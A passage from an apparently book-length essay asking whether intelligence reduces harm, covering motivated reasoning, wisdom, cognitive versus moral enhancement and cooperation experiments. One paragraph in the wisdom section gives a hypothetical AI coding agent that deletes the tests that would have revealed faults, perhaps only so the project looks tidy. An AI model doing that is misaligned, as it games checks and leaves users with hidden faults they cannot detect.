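Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to address it. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. Participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, policing or taxes. They showed an own-side bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped by almost exactly the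 same amount whether the right answer suited them or not. On gun control, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of what Kahan found, though the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence so far, and it counts against Kahan's view. More numerate people were more accurate even on divisive subjects, which partly supports the limitation view. But across the five subjects they were no less biased than others, which fits Stanovich's findings.

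The pattern in the climate survey has held up better, at least in the United States. PsyPost describes a study of 1,267 Americans, surveyed between February and July 2020, in which political division over the coronavirus was stronger among people with higher cognitive ability. But in the Bristol study, higher scorers were more likely to believe that the climate is changing, so the pattern may depend on a country's politics.

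Able people can also disagree more without being more biased. Suppose two neighbours start out undecided about whether gun control reduces crime. One trusts a newspaper that reports that it does, and the other trusts one that reports the opposite. Each report doubles the odds its reader gives to the newspaper's claim. After one report, the first neighbour thinks it 67 per cent likely that gun control works, and the second thinks it 33 per cent likely. After five reports, they are at 97 and 3 per cent. If more able people read and remember more reports, they will end up further apart, even if they have no wish to defend their own side. They may be wrong about whom to trust, but that is a factual mistake they may have had little reason to suspect.

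In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched what they already believed. Their politics still made a difference of 8 points after accounting for those beliefs. Prior beliefs and politics therefore both seem to influence how people read evidence, and neither effect was larger in more numerate people.

### Problems that analysis cannot solve

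*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of wisdom that may explain why intelligence adds so little to it. The account begins with problems that analysis can't solve. In some, the values at stake have no common scale, as when someone must choose between a career and caring for a dying parent. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the decision will change what the person wants. Sometimes a best answer exists, but finding it would take far too much computing.

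On this account, people handle such problems with two kinds of strategy. The first includes rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and stories about what causes what. These often conflict, so people also need the second kind, metacognition (thinking about their own thinking), to choose among them. In one example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, has a puzzling patient. One rule is to trust her own judgement, and another is to trust whoever knows most. She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms and that a much more junior colleague knows the patient's history better, so she asks for the colleague's opinion. Metacognition also involves checking whether she has the facts needed to apply a rule and whether the resulting action makes sense.

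More intelligence would make some of these problems easier. A faster mind can finish longer calculations, and one that has learned more will meet fewer situations that are completely new to it. Greater intelligence would help less with predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately makes the forecast useful for less than a week longer. No amount of calculation will provide a common measure for comparing a career with the needs of a dying parent.

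Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems have become smarter without becoming equally wise, and that better metacognition would make them safer. They suspect that wiser machines would not bring the same danger as smarter ones, because people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. But one of their examples of wisdom is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. Ron's method would work just as well for a corrupt candidate. A swindler also benefits from knowing his limits, seeing his victim's point of view and planning for failure. The common model of 2019 lists moral aims separately from these skills, and those aims may explain why wise people are cooperative. Johnson and colleagues themselves ask whether someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends.

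### Is wisdom just intelligence that looks further ahead?

Others would say that wisdom is only intelligence applied to more considerations over a longer time. On this view, whatever an agent wants, it has reason to think ahead, consider the people its actions affect and avoid losses it can't undo. A sufficiently intelligent agent would do all of this, so it wouldn't need wisdom as a separate ability. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis and argues against it, though he accepts that smarter systems do these things better on average.

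Chang mainly argues that intelligence involves pursuing a given goal, while wisdom involves judging whether anyone should pursue it. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible gains no reason to question that goal by getting better at making them. This argument is convincing for final goals but less so for instrumental goals, which intelligent agents revise whenever they find a better means. Chang also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but anyone who thinks wisdom comes with intelligence is likely to reject it, so it can't settle the dispute.

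Some of his examples could support either side. In one, a patient takes painkillers for his back and carries on as normal while the injury gets worse. He presumably wants a healthy back, so he lacks only foresight. In another, someone asks an AI coding agent to clean up a software project, and it deletes the tests that would have revealed faults. If the agent did not realise that its user needed the tests, a more intelligent agent would have kept them. If it did realise, but only wanted the project to look tidy, more intelligence would not have saved them.

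Chang wants three things settled before an AI system acts: how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses are beyond repair. Suppose a developer plans to drain a marsh and build houses on it. With more reasoning power, she could work out that water the marsh now absorbs will flood a village downstream in about 30 years. She might also notice that a species of frog found only in this marsh will die out. Given enough information, intelligence can plausibly provide most of this foresight, which is one part of wisdom.

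Intelligence is less likely to make her honest with herself. She has money at stake, so she may look for mistakes in the flood forecast but not in her sales forecast. If a planning inspector told her to examine both equally, her intelligence would help her do it well, but Stanovich's findings suggest it would not make her more likely to do so on her own. An artificial agent with no stake in the answer might not have this problem, though one that gained from the houses might.

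Suppose she does accept the flood forecast. She will have sold the houses long before the flood, and she may not care about frogs. She can't learn from the forecast how much the villagers and the frogs should matter. Like the skipper who knows how many dolphins his nets will drown, she may foresee the harm and go ahead anyway, using the forecast mainly to decide how soon to sell.

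## Would humanity do less harm if it were smarter, or does it need better motives?

The developer foresees that her houses will flood a village, and she builds them anyway. If she were more intelligent, she might find a way to build without causing a flood, and if she cared more about the villagers, she might decide not to build. Philosophers have debated which kind of change humanity needs more, because drugs and genetic engineering might one day offer both. *Cognitive enhancement* means improving abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning, and *moral enhancement* means giving people morally better motives.

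### The case for smarter people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg write that society would solve many of its pressing problems more easily if people were smarter, wiser or more creative. Their paper *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) argues that even small gains could do a lot of good if many people had them. They cite an estimate that each extra IQ point raises a man's income by 2.1 per cent and a woman's by 3.6 per cent. They note that governments already protect people's brains, for example by restricting lead in paint and tap water, and that no policy they know of aims to make people less intelligent. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) adds that people with higher cognitive ability have fewer accidents and seem to think more about the future.

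Most of these benefits go to the enhanced people or to the economy, and richer people usually have larger carbon footprints. The case for expecting less harm depends more on the problems smarter people would solve, such as how to make vaccines and clean energy sooner and more cheaply.

In *If Only We Were Smarter!* (2010), the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Verdoux, questions whether more intelligence would help. Torres argues that people's power to destroy has grown along with their intelligence. Larger brains came with the first stone tools. Better tools probably helped people hunt many large animals to extinction as the last ice age ended. Species now die out at roughly 100 times the usual rate, and the gravest threats to humanity come from technologies that only an intelligent species could invent. Meanwhile, IQ scores rose steadily in industrialised countries during the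 twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect.

Nobody could have built a nuclear weapon without great intelligence, so Torres is right about where these risks come from. But most of the damage to nature happened in the last 10,000 years, and human brains have not grown noticeably in that time. Like the growing slaughter of pigs since 1379, this damage is better evidence about capability than about intelligence.

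The past also can't show what the next increase in intelligence would do. A toddler can't start a car, a ten-year-old might start one and crash it, and most adults drive safely. Someone who had met only toddlers and ten-year-olds would conclude that growing up makes people more dangerous.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, because it gives small groups and even individuals the means to kill millions. In a large population, a few people will want to use those means, and nobody yet knows how to improve everyone's motives enough to prevent this. Smarter people would speed up science, so Persson and Savulescu concluded that cognitive enhancement would add to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

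In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) start from the claim that harming is easier than helping. They give the example of a driver, who could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd but may never have a chance to save as many. A rescuer has to come across people in danger and be able to remove the danger. A life also depends on many conditions at once, so removing any one of them is enough to end it, while restoring one saves it only if all the others stay in place.

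The bioethicist John Harris found it totally implausible that harming is easier than helping, as Persson and Savulescu claim. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he describes Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up a plane with 290 people aboard in 2009. Vaccines save far more people than Schuringa did, and just as quickly once they exist. The campaign that eradicated smallpox ended a disease that had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it continues to save lives every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that the campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas starting an epidemic takes less time and less medical knowledge.

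Harris also points out that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him first. But as Persson and Savulescu answer, the rescue would last only until the next madman came along, whereas the destruction would be permanent.

Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that a single person can usually do more harm than good in a day, but it doesn't follow that more harm than good gets done. Medicine has saved far more lives than terrorists have taken, because millions of people work to cure the sick and very few try to infect them. The danger is that this balance depends on how few people want to do great harm and how few of those have the means.

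### One person in a million

Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Suppose that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and that nothing would stop them. If N people have the means, the expected number of catastrophes is N divided by a million. The chance that at least one happens is

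1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ.

The last column of the table shows how good safeguards, such as police work or vaccines, would have to be to keep that chance at about 1 per cent.

| People with the means | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | None |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

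Each time the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows tenfold, safeguards must fail a tenth as often to keep the risk about the same. Better motives could also offset a tenfold increase if only one person in ten million, instead of one in a million, were willing to cause a catastrophe. The effects of better safeguards and better motives multiply. With a million people able to cause a catastrophe, the chance returns to about 1 per cent if willing people become ten times rarer and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten.

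Moral enhancement would struggle to achieve this alone. Suppose a treatment worked perfectly and 90 per cent of people took it. If would-be killers took it as readily as everyone else, the danger would fall by 90 per cent. If only half of them took it, the danger would halve, and it would return to its old level once twice as many people had the means. Torres later argued, in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, that moral enhancement could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous. For example, a stronger sense of justice might push someone towards violence if he already thought that humanity deserved punishment for what it does to animals.

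Cognitive enhancement could change both how many people are able to cause mass harm and how well safeguards work. If it doubled the number of people who can make a deadly virus, but also helped doctors stop two-thirds of the outbreaks they would previously have failed to stop, the danger would fall by a third. If doctors stopped only one-third of those outbreaks, the danger would rise by a third. Much of the disagreement between Harris and his opponents is about which outcome is more likely, and neither side has measurements that could settle it.

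Harris adds that people can cause disasters by accident. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its village idiots. If, among a million people with the means to cause a catastrophe, one would do so on purpose and ten by mistake, removing all malice would still leave ten catastrophes, while halving the mistakes would leave six. More intelligent people might make fewer mistakes, although people who cared more about others might also be more careful. Better motives would matter more if malice were the more common cause, but nobody knows the real proportions.

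### What climate change asks of people

People can change the climate without malice. *Moral Enhancement* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) describes climate change as a social dilemma with billions of polluters. It argues that human motives evolved to suit groups of no more than about 150 people, in which people cared about their family and friends, mistrusted strangers and concentrated on the near future. They felt responsible for harm they had plainly caused themselves, but less so for harm they caused as part of a crowd. These feelings do little to restrain someone who drives a petrol car, because most of the victims live far away or are not yet born, and nobody can trace a drought to one driver.

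Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy can make up for this. Some people hope it can because of the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority voting. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the right policy, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 49 per cent chance, it will be wrong just as often. Savulescu and Persson think that voters' shared bias towards the near future and the people close to them pushes their chance of choosing correctly below 50 per cent.

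The same arithmetic could support Bostrom and Sandberg, since raising each voter's chance of judging correctly from 49 to 51 per cent would reverse the result. Better reasoning could produce that improvement if voters had misunderstood the forecasts. It would have less effect on a voter who understands the forecasts but prefers cheap petrol now.

Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, also doubt that technology can solve the whole problem. They give the example of hydrogen cars. Drivers won't buy the cars while they are expensive and filling stations are scarce, but the cars won't get cheaper until more drivers buy them.

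Solar panels and batteries have since become so much cheaper that many people buy them just to save money. This supports cognitive enhancement, because a good invention can reduce how much people need to care about a harm in order to avoid it, as a cheap substitute for chicken would. But governments subsidised solar power for years while it was expensive, partly out of concern for the climate. Without that concern, the price might have fallen much later.

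### Can reasoning supply the motive?

Harris thinks that moral improvement depends largely on knowledge and reasoning. The philosopher Tom Douglas had suggested that a treatment could improve people by weakening certain emotions, such as aversion to some racial groups. Harris answers that racial aversion usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and is unlikely to be a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and new laws with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past hundred years. But public disapproval and laws can also change behaviour without correcting beliefs, since a man who keeps his prejudices may still treat people fairly because he fears his neighbours' contempt or a fine.

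Persson and Savulescu agree that reasoning helps against racism, but they think people can know what is right and still lack the motive to do it. Harris himself says people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. Research on meat eating gives each side some support. A class on factory farming changed what some students bought, as Harris would expect, but many people who already disapproved of factory farming kept eating the meat.

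Harris also worries that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom and leave nothing to praise, since he sees no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would act for the same reasons as the kindest people do now. On their view, a woman who would never consider robbing her neighbour is no less free than one who often feels tempted to.

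Harris accused his opponents of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, even though faster science might save lives. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that such a delay would hold back moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever proposed a delay, since they need science to find treatments for moral enhancement, and they ask why people can't have both kinds of enhancement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris would welcome a drug that reliably improved people's motives, but he doubts that there will ever be one.

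The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether reasoning can lead someone who cares little about others to care more.

### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer described one way reasoning might do this. Early humans, like other social animals, cared for their relatives and returned favours. Once they could talk, they also had to justify themselves to the group. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat has to give a reason that the others could accept, such as a rule that whoever makes the kill gets the most. He must then accept the rule when somebody else makes the kill.

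A person who accepts that his own interests count no more than his neighbour's can then ask why his tribe's interests should count more than another tribe's, and later why humans' interests should count more than other animals'. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go when they stepped on.

The first step is the most convincing, because the hunter needs the agreement of people who could throw him out. He doesn't need to persuade a distant tribe, and a pig can't object to his reasons. A group could follow its rules consistently while applying them only to its own members. To extend them further, its members must want reasons that would satisfy an outsider.

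The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the idea of the escalator to history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He suggested that people became better at abstract thinking during the twentieth century, as the Flynn effect seems to show, and that this helped them see beyond their own point of view. This change could explain why the second half of the century had fewer large wars, less violent crime, more equal rights and less cruelty to animals. Pinker also calculated that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society.

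Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning may have been the main force behind these improvements, but they deny that it could have worked from self-interest alone. A traveller who finds an injured stranger in the wilderness might calculate correctly that he would gain most by robbing and killing him. The traveller's sympathy may spread to the stranger if he reasons that the stranger's race makes no relevant difference, but he must already have some sympathy for people like himself.

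Pinker's historical evidence is also less clear than it looks. He uses the rise in IQ scores to help explain peace, while Torres links the same rise to growing destruction. Both trends may be real, but two things that increase in the same century may be unrelated. By Pinker's figure of three points a decade, scores would have risen by about 13 points between 1900 and 1945, which includes both world wars. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while scores were still rising. People may have become less cruel to animals, but they also came to kill far more of them for food.

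### Who has left the circle?

The escalator is supposed to widen the moral circle. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the circle has also shrunk, and that people overlook this because they no longer think the excluded beings matter. The ancient Greeks gave their gods food, treasure and a say in affairs of state. Many societies fed their dead ancestors and kept land in the family for the ancestors' sake. Europeans later ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Today, courts may set aside a dead person's wishes, and people sell the family house when prices are high.

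Gwern's list also includes fetuses, if they count as human, and prisoners. He quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 men in the United States wake up in solitary confinement every day, and a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008. He doubts that prison is much better than flogging, which modern readers find barbaric.

In some of these cases, people's beliefs about facts changed more than their moral concern. Gwern quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who said that people who don't believe in witches deserve no moral credit for not executing them. By the same reasoning, people who stop feeding Apollo because they don't think he exists have not become more callous. Prisoners are a better example for Gwern because everyone knows they exist and can suffer.

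Even if the circle of moral concern did narrow, that would not necessarily be a loss. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, replies that people can extend concern too far, for instance to sacred objects that have no interests. Better reasoning might therefore remove some things from the circle and add others, depending on whether they can be harmed.

Ruiz also separates the circle's width, meaning who counts at all, from its depth, meaning how much they count. This helps explain how factory farming could grow at the same time as concern for animals. A country that bans beating pigs has included them in the circle, but it may still let farmers keep them in crowded sheds to save a few pence on a packet of bacon.

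A society can also reduce harm without waiting for its members to become much cleverer or kinder. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, recommends institutions that make the limits of human psychology irrelevant, and Ruiz values institutions that make people behave decently as a matter of course, without needing to be heroic. Prisons, which are on Gwern's list, show how this could work. He quotes reviewers of the Justice Department's figures who estimated that if every adult prison and jail in 2008 had done as well as the better half, the number of people abused in them would have fallen from 199,500 to about 93,100. The worse prisons would have needed to copy rules and supervision that already worked elsewhere, which takes little intelligence, but somebody in charge would have had to care enough about prisoners to insist on it.

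## Do better reasoners cooperate more?

Prisoners depend on their guards' concern because they can do little for the guards in return. People who can reward or punish one another may cooperate even without caring about each other, because each expects to gain. This gives intelligence another way to reduce harm, since a good reasoner should be quicker to see when cooperation benefits them. Game theorists have worked out when it does, and economists have tested whether more intelligent people are more likely to cooperate in those situations.

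### Two skippers and a lobster ground

The standard model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player social dilemma named after a story in which two prisoners can each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other. Suppose two skippers, Anna and Ben, share a lobster ground and agree how many pots each may set. Each season, each can keep the agreement (cooperate) or set extra pots at night (defect). The table shows their earnings in thousands of pounds, with Anna's first.

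| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they share the ground for only one season, Anna earns more by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position, so two selfish skippers earn 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Foresight can't help them, because nothing Anna does this season affects how Ben will treat her later. Different values could help, because Anna would cooperate whatever Ben did if she cared about each pound he earned more than two-thirds as much as a pound of her own.

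Now suppose that after each season there is a probability p that they will share the ground for another. Ben cooperates until Anna defects, and then defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Anna always cooperates, she can expect to earn

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

If she defects at once, she earns 5 this season and 1 in every later one, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

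3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another season | Anna's expected earnings if she cooperates | If she defects at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Defecting gains her 2 now and loses her 2 in every later season. When p is 0.5, she can expect one later season on average, so the gain equals the expected loss.

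When there may be another season, foresight can therefore lead a skipper to cooperate. A skipper who considers only this season's catch will defect however likely the next season is. Patience also matters. If p is 0.8 but Anna values next season's money only half as much as this season's, she will act as if p were 0.4 and defect.

Even then, cooperation is possible but not certain. If each skipper expects the other to defect every season, defecting is the best reply at any value of p, and two perfect reasoners can go on earning 1 a season for years. The value of p needed for cooperation also depends on how defection is punished. If Ben plays tit for tat, copying whatever Anna did the season before, she can defect once, accept one bad season and then go back to earning 3. To deter her, p must be at least two-thirds.

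Ben must also be able to tell that she has defected. With fifty boats, he may not know who set the extra pots, and if he retaliates by setting more, he hurts the honest skippers too. The threat of retaliation is even weaker on an open sea, where new ships keep arriving.

### When both know the last season

Suppose the council will close the lobster ground after ten seasons, and both skippers know it. The tenth season is like a single game, so both will defect. In the ninth, Anna can see that Ben will defect in the tenth whatever she does, so she has no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to the eighth season and so on back to the first. Two perfect reasoners who each know the other is one will defect from the first season and earn 10 each, while two skippers who never thought of it might earn 30 each.

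The mathematician Abraham Neyman found that limited memory can make cooperation possible. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the players are as selfish as before and still choose the best strategy they can, but that strategy can only be so complex. In effect, each player must play through a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state sets the next move, and the other player's move determines which state follows. A machine with few states can't remember much, so it can't keep track of how many seasons have passed.

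Suppose Ben's machine plays grim trigger, which needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Anna would do best to cooperate for nine seasons and defect in the tenth, which would earn her 32 instead of 30. But her machine would have to count the seasons, using nine states for cooperating and a tenth for defecting. With only nine states, it can start defecting no later than the ninth season. Anna would then earn 5 and 1 in the last two seasons, the same total as the 3 and 3 she would have earned by cooperating. Defecting earlier would earn her less. So if neither machine has more than nine states, neither skipper can improve on grim trigger, and both earn 30.

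Neyman's theorem also covers machines with far more states than they need to count the seasons. The number of states can be as large as the cube of the number of seasons, or any other fixed power, provided the game is long enough. Players can then keep each other from counting to the end by starting with a complicated sequence of moves that each machine must follow exactly to avoid punishment. Storing the sequence uses up states that a machine would need for counting. In a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman notes that cooperation fails again if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, because the machines can then carry out any strategy.

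In this model, the players gain from a limit that they share and know about. If both skippers bought machines with ten states, grim trigger would no longer be safe, and they could both end up poorer. But the arrangement is fragile because, as *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects, a pattern that works by using up a machine's capacity will collapse with any noise, such as an occasional mistaken move.

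Some limits make cooperation harder. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who want the highest average payoff and, among equally profitable machines, prefer the one with the fewest states. He showed that steady cooperation can't be a solution for such players, even if the game never ends. If Ben always cooperates, Anna never uses the state that would punish him, so she removes it, and Ben can then defect safely.

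Perfect reasoners may also cooperate if they are unsure about each other. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows how doubts about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why people cooperate in experiments where they know which round is the last. If Anna thinks Ben may be someone who always returns a favour, she can gain by cooperating until near the end. Ben can gain by letting her think so, even if he is completely selfish.

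It is unclear whether people who are good at backward induction do worse because of it. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested chess players on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take most of a growing pot of money or to pass. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the money immediately, although both would gain by passing for a while. In their 2009 study, chess players took the money early far more often than students did. But Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported in 2011 that chess players almost never took it on the first turn, even though many of them used backward induction correctly in another game.

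### Simon on taking advice

Neyman's players never give anything up for others, but Simon thought that bounded rationality could also explain people who do. His paper *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) defined altruism as behaviour that lowers a person's own fitness, roughly the number of children they raise, but increases average fitness in their society. It is hard to see how natural selection could favour altruists. Many biologists had concluded that, except towards close relatives, apparent altruism is done in the hope of a return.

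Simon's answer was *docility*, by which he meant a readiness to learn from other people and accept what they say without checking all of it. Docility is useful because nobody has time to check everything themselves, such as which mushrooms are poisonous. But docile people will also accept some advice that benefits others at their expense, because they can't easily tell which advice that is.

Suppose that villagers who follow their village's advice about food and farming raise 5 per cent more children. The village also teaches that decent people share food with strangers, which reduces the gain to 3 per cent. Someone who accepts all this advice still raises more children than someone who accepts none, so docile people become more common, and altruism spreads with them. A villager clever enough to follow only the beneficial advice would keep the full 5 per cent gain and would not share. If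 Simon was right, greater intelligence could make people less altruistic if they used it to work out which social rules benefit them.

The argument depends on what the village teaches. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a review by Thorbjørn Knudsen, examines the assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. If the village is wrong about which mushrooms are safe, docility will kill people. Even a village with good advice might teach its members to raid the next village. Raiding could also be altruistic in Simon's sense, because the raiders risk their lives and their neighbours share the loot. Docility makes people more willing to make sacrifices for their society, but outsiders and animals may be no better off.

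### What groups of clever people did

A 2008 comparison of experiments at different universities found that cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points on the university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about intelligence. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015) tested the connection more directly.

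The three economists gave 130 people at the University of Warwick a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Two days later they brought the 66 higher scorers and the 64 lower scorers back for separate sessions, without telling them how the groups were formed. In each session, people played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. In each round, two players who both cooperated got 48 points each, and two who both defected got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12.

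After each round there was a 0.75 chance of another. By the formula above, cooperation could last if that chance was at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so these players had strong reasons to cooperate. A defector gained only 2 points immediately and risked losing 23 in every later round.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. After roughly 20 rounds, cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others.

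| | Higher-scoring groups | Lower-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round of a game (average over all games) | Nearly 80% | Just over 50% |
| Estimated use of "always defect", first five games | 34% | 34% |
| Estimated use of "always defect", last five games | 4% | 51% |
| Average points per round | 38.5 | 33.3 |

The more intelligent groups evidently learned to cooperate, rather than starting out more willing to. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016, revised 2017), a later and larger version of the research, examines how. In the 2017 revision, cooperation reached 80 to 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the others. Lower scorers were more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for 2 points. When a partner defected, both groups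 usually retaliated, and the higher scorers may have done so slightly more often.

The researchers also tried games in which nobody could gain in the short run by ceasing to cooperate. In one, the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by catching a hare alone. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped people mainly when they had to pass up a small immediate gain to keep a larger one.

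The better reasoners do not seem to have been kinder. When the researchers asked afterwards why people had cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to say that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. In other sessions, the researchers grouped people by personality. Agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and helpful, cooperated more at first, but the difference faded. The ability to stick to a good strategy had a more lasting effect in this game than agreeableness did.

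### When the future is short

Another 60 people, 30 higher-scoring and 30 lower-scoring, played the same game with only a 0.5 chance of another round. Cooperation declined in both groups. The higher scorers cooperated in 12 per cent of choices in one session and 17 per cent in another, compared with 16 and 30 per cent for the lower scorers. The experimenters stopped one of the lower-scoring sessions when a participant shouted "Lets Cooperate!" in the 24th round. The later version of the paper, which included more sessions, reported similarly low rates in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where cooperation rose.

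This shows that intelligent people don't always cooperate, and that they can miss an opportunity. The 0.5 chance of another round was well above 0.08, and steady cooperators would have earned nearly twice as much as steady defectors. But cooperating had become riskier. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger loses 13 points in the first round if the partner always defects. If the partner also plays grim trigger, it gains an average of 67 points over a game when the chance of another round is 0.75, but only 21 when the chance is 0.5. So grim trigger is worth trying at 0.75 if at least 16 per cent of partners play it too, and at 0.5 only if at least 38 per cent do.

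Someone who understands the game perfectly may therefore still defect because they don't trust their partner to cooperate. Two such people would be better off if they could make a binding agreement, or even just talk, as the participant who shouted seems to have realised.

### Clever and less clever players together

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared separate and mixed groups at the University of Heidelberg. In the study, 54 higher scorers and 54 lower scorers played in separate sessions, and another 106 people played in sessions that mixed the two. The payoffs were the same as at Warwick, and the chance of another round was again 0.75.

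Cooperation and average earnings were higher overall when the groups were mixed, because mixing helped the lower scorers more than it hurt the higher scorers. In the first 20 games, people in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22 per cent less often than people in mixed sessions and earned about 5.6 points less, while people in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 per cent more often and earned about 2.5 points more. After 20 games, the higher-scoring sessions no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed ones, but the lower-scoring sessions were still behind.

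Cooperation rose even in the lower-scoring sessions at Heidelberg, though more slowly than in the others, so the decline at Warwick does not happen in every lower-scoring group. Many of the lower scorers were also of average intelligence or a little above, because the researchers recruited participants at universities and split them by score near the middle.

After a partner defected, higher scorers were less likely to cooperate again in mixed groups than in groups made up only of higher scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players more often make mistakes carrying out their strategies. If partners often defect by accident, cooperation breaks down more often and is worth less, so harsher strategies do better. A more intelligent player may therefore treat people worse just because they are less reliable.

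*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which players received information about each other's intelligence. This information reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted partners of lower ability less. Participants also played the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, higher scorers tried to force the one they preferred, which disrupted coordination. When the outcomes were more unequal, they gave way instead.

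### Does thinking make people selfish?

Players in all these repeated games could gain by cooperating, whereas one-off games show what people do when they can't gain from it. Proto and colleagues mention a 2009 study of a game in which one person can send money to another, who can then send some back. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player would send nothing. People with higher IQ scores still sent more. As second players, they returned more when they had been sent a lot and less when they had been sent little. That looks more like a habit of reciprocating than careful selfishness, though people who send more may just be better at guessing that others will reciprocate.

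David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in 2012 that people's first impulse is generous and that deliberation makes them more selfish. In their public goods game, four strangers each decided how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among them. Each dollar contributed made the group a dollar richer but returned only 50 cents to the contributor. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least that long.

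Their explanation fits the lobster example well. In daily life people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so they get used to cooperating. In a one-off game with strangers, their first impulse is still to cooperate. If they stop to think, they may realise that this time they can keep the money without consequences. On this view, more thought would make people less cooperative whenever selfishness would benefit them.

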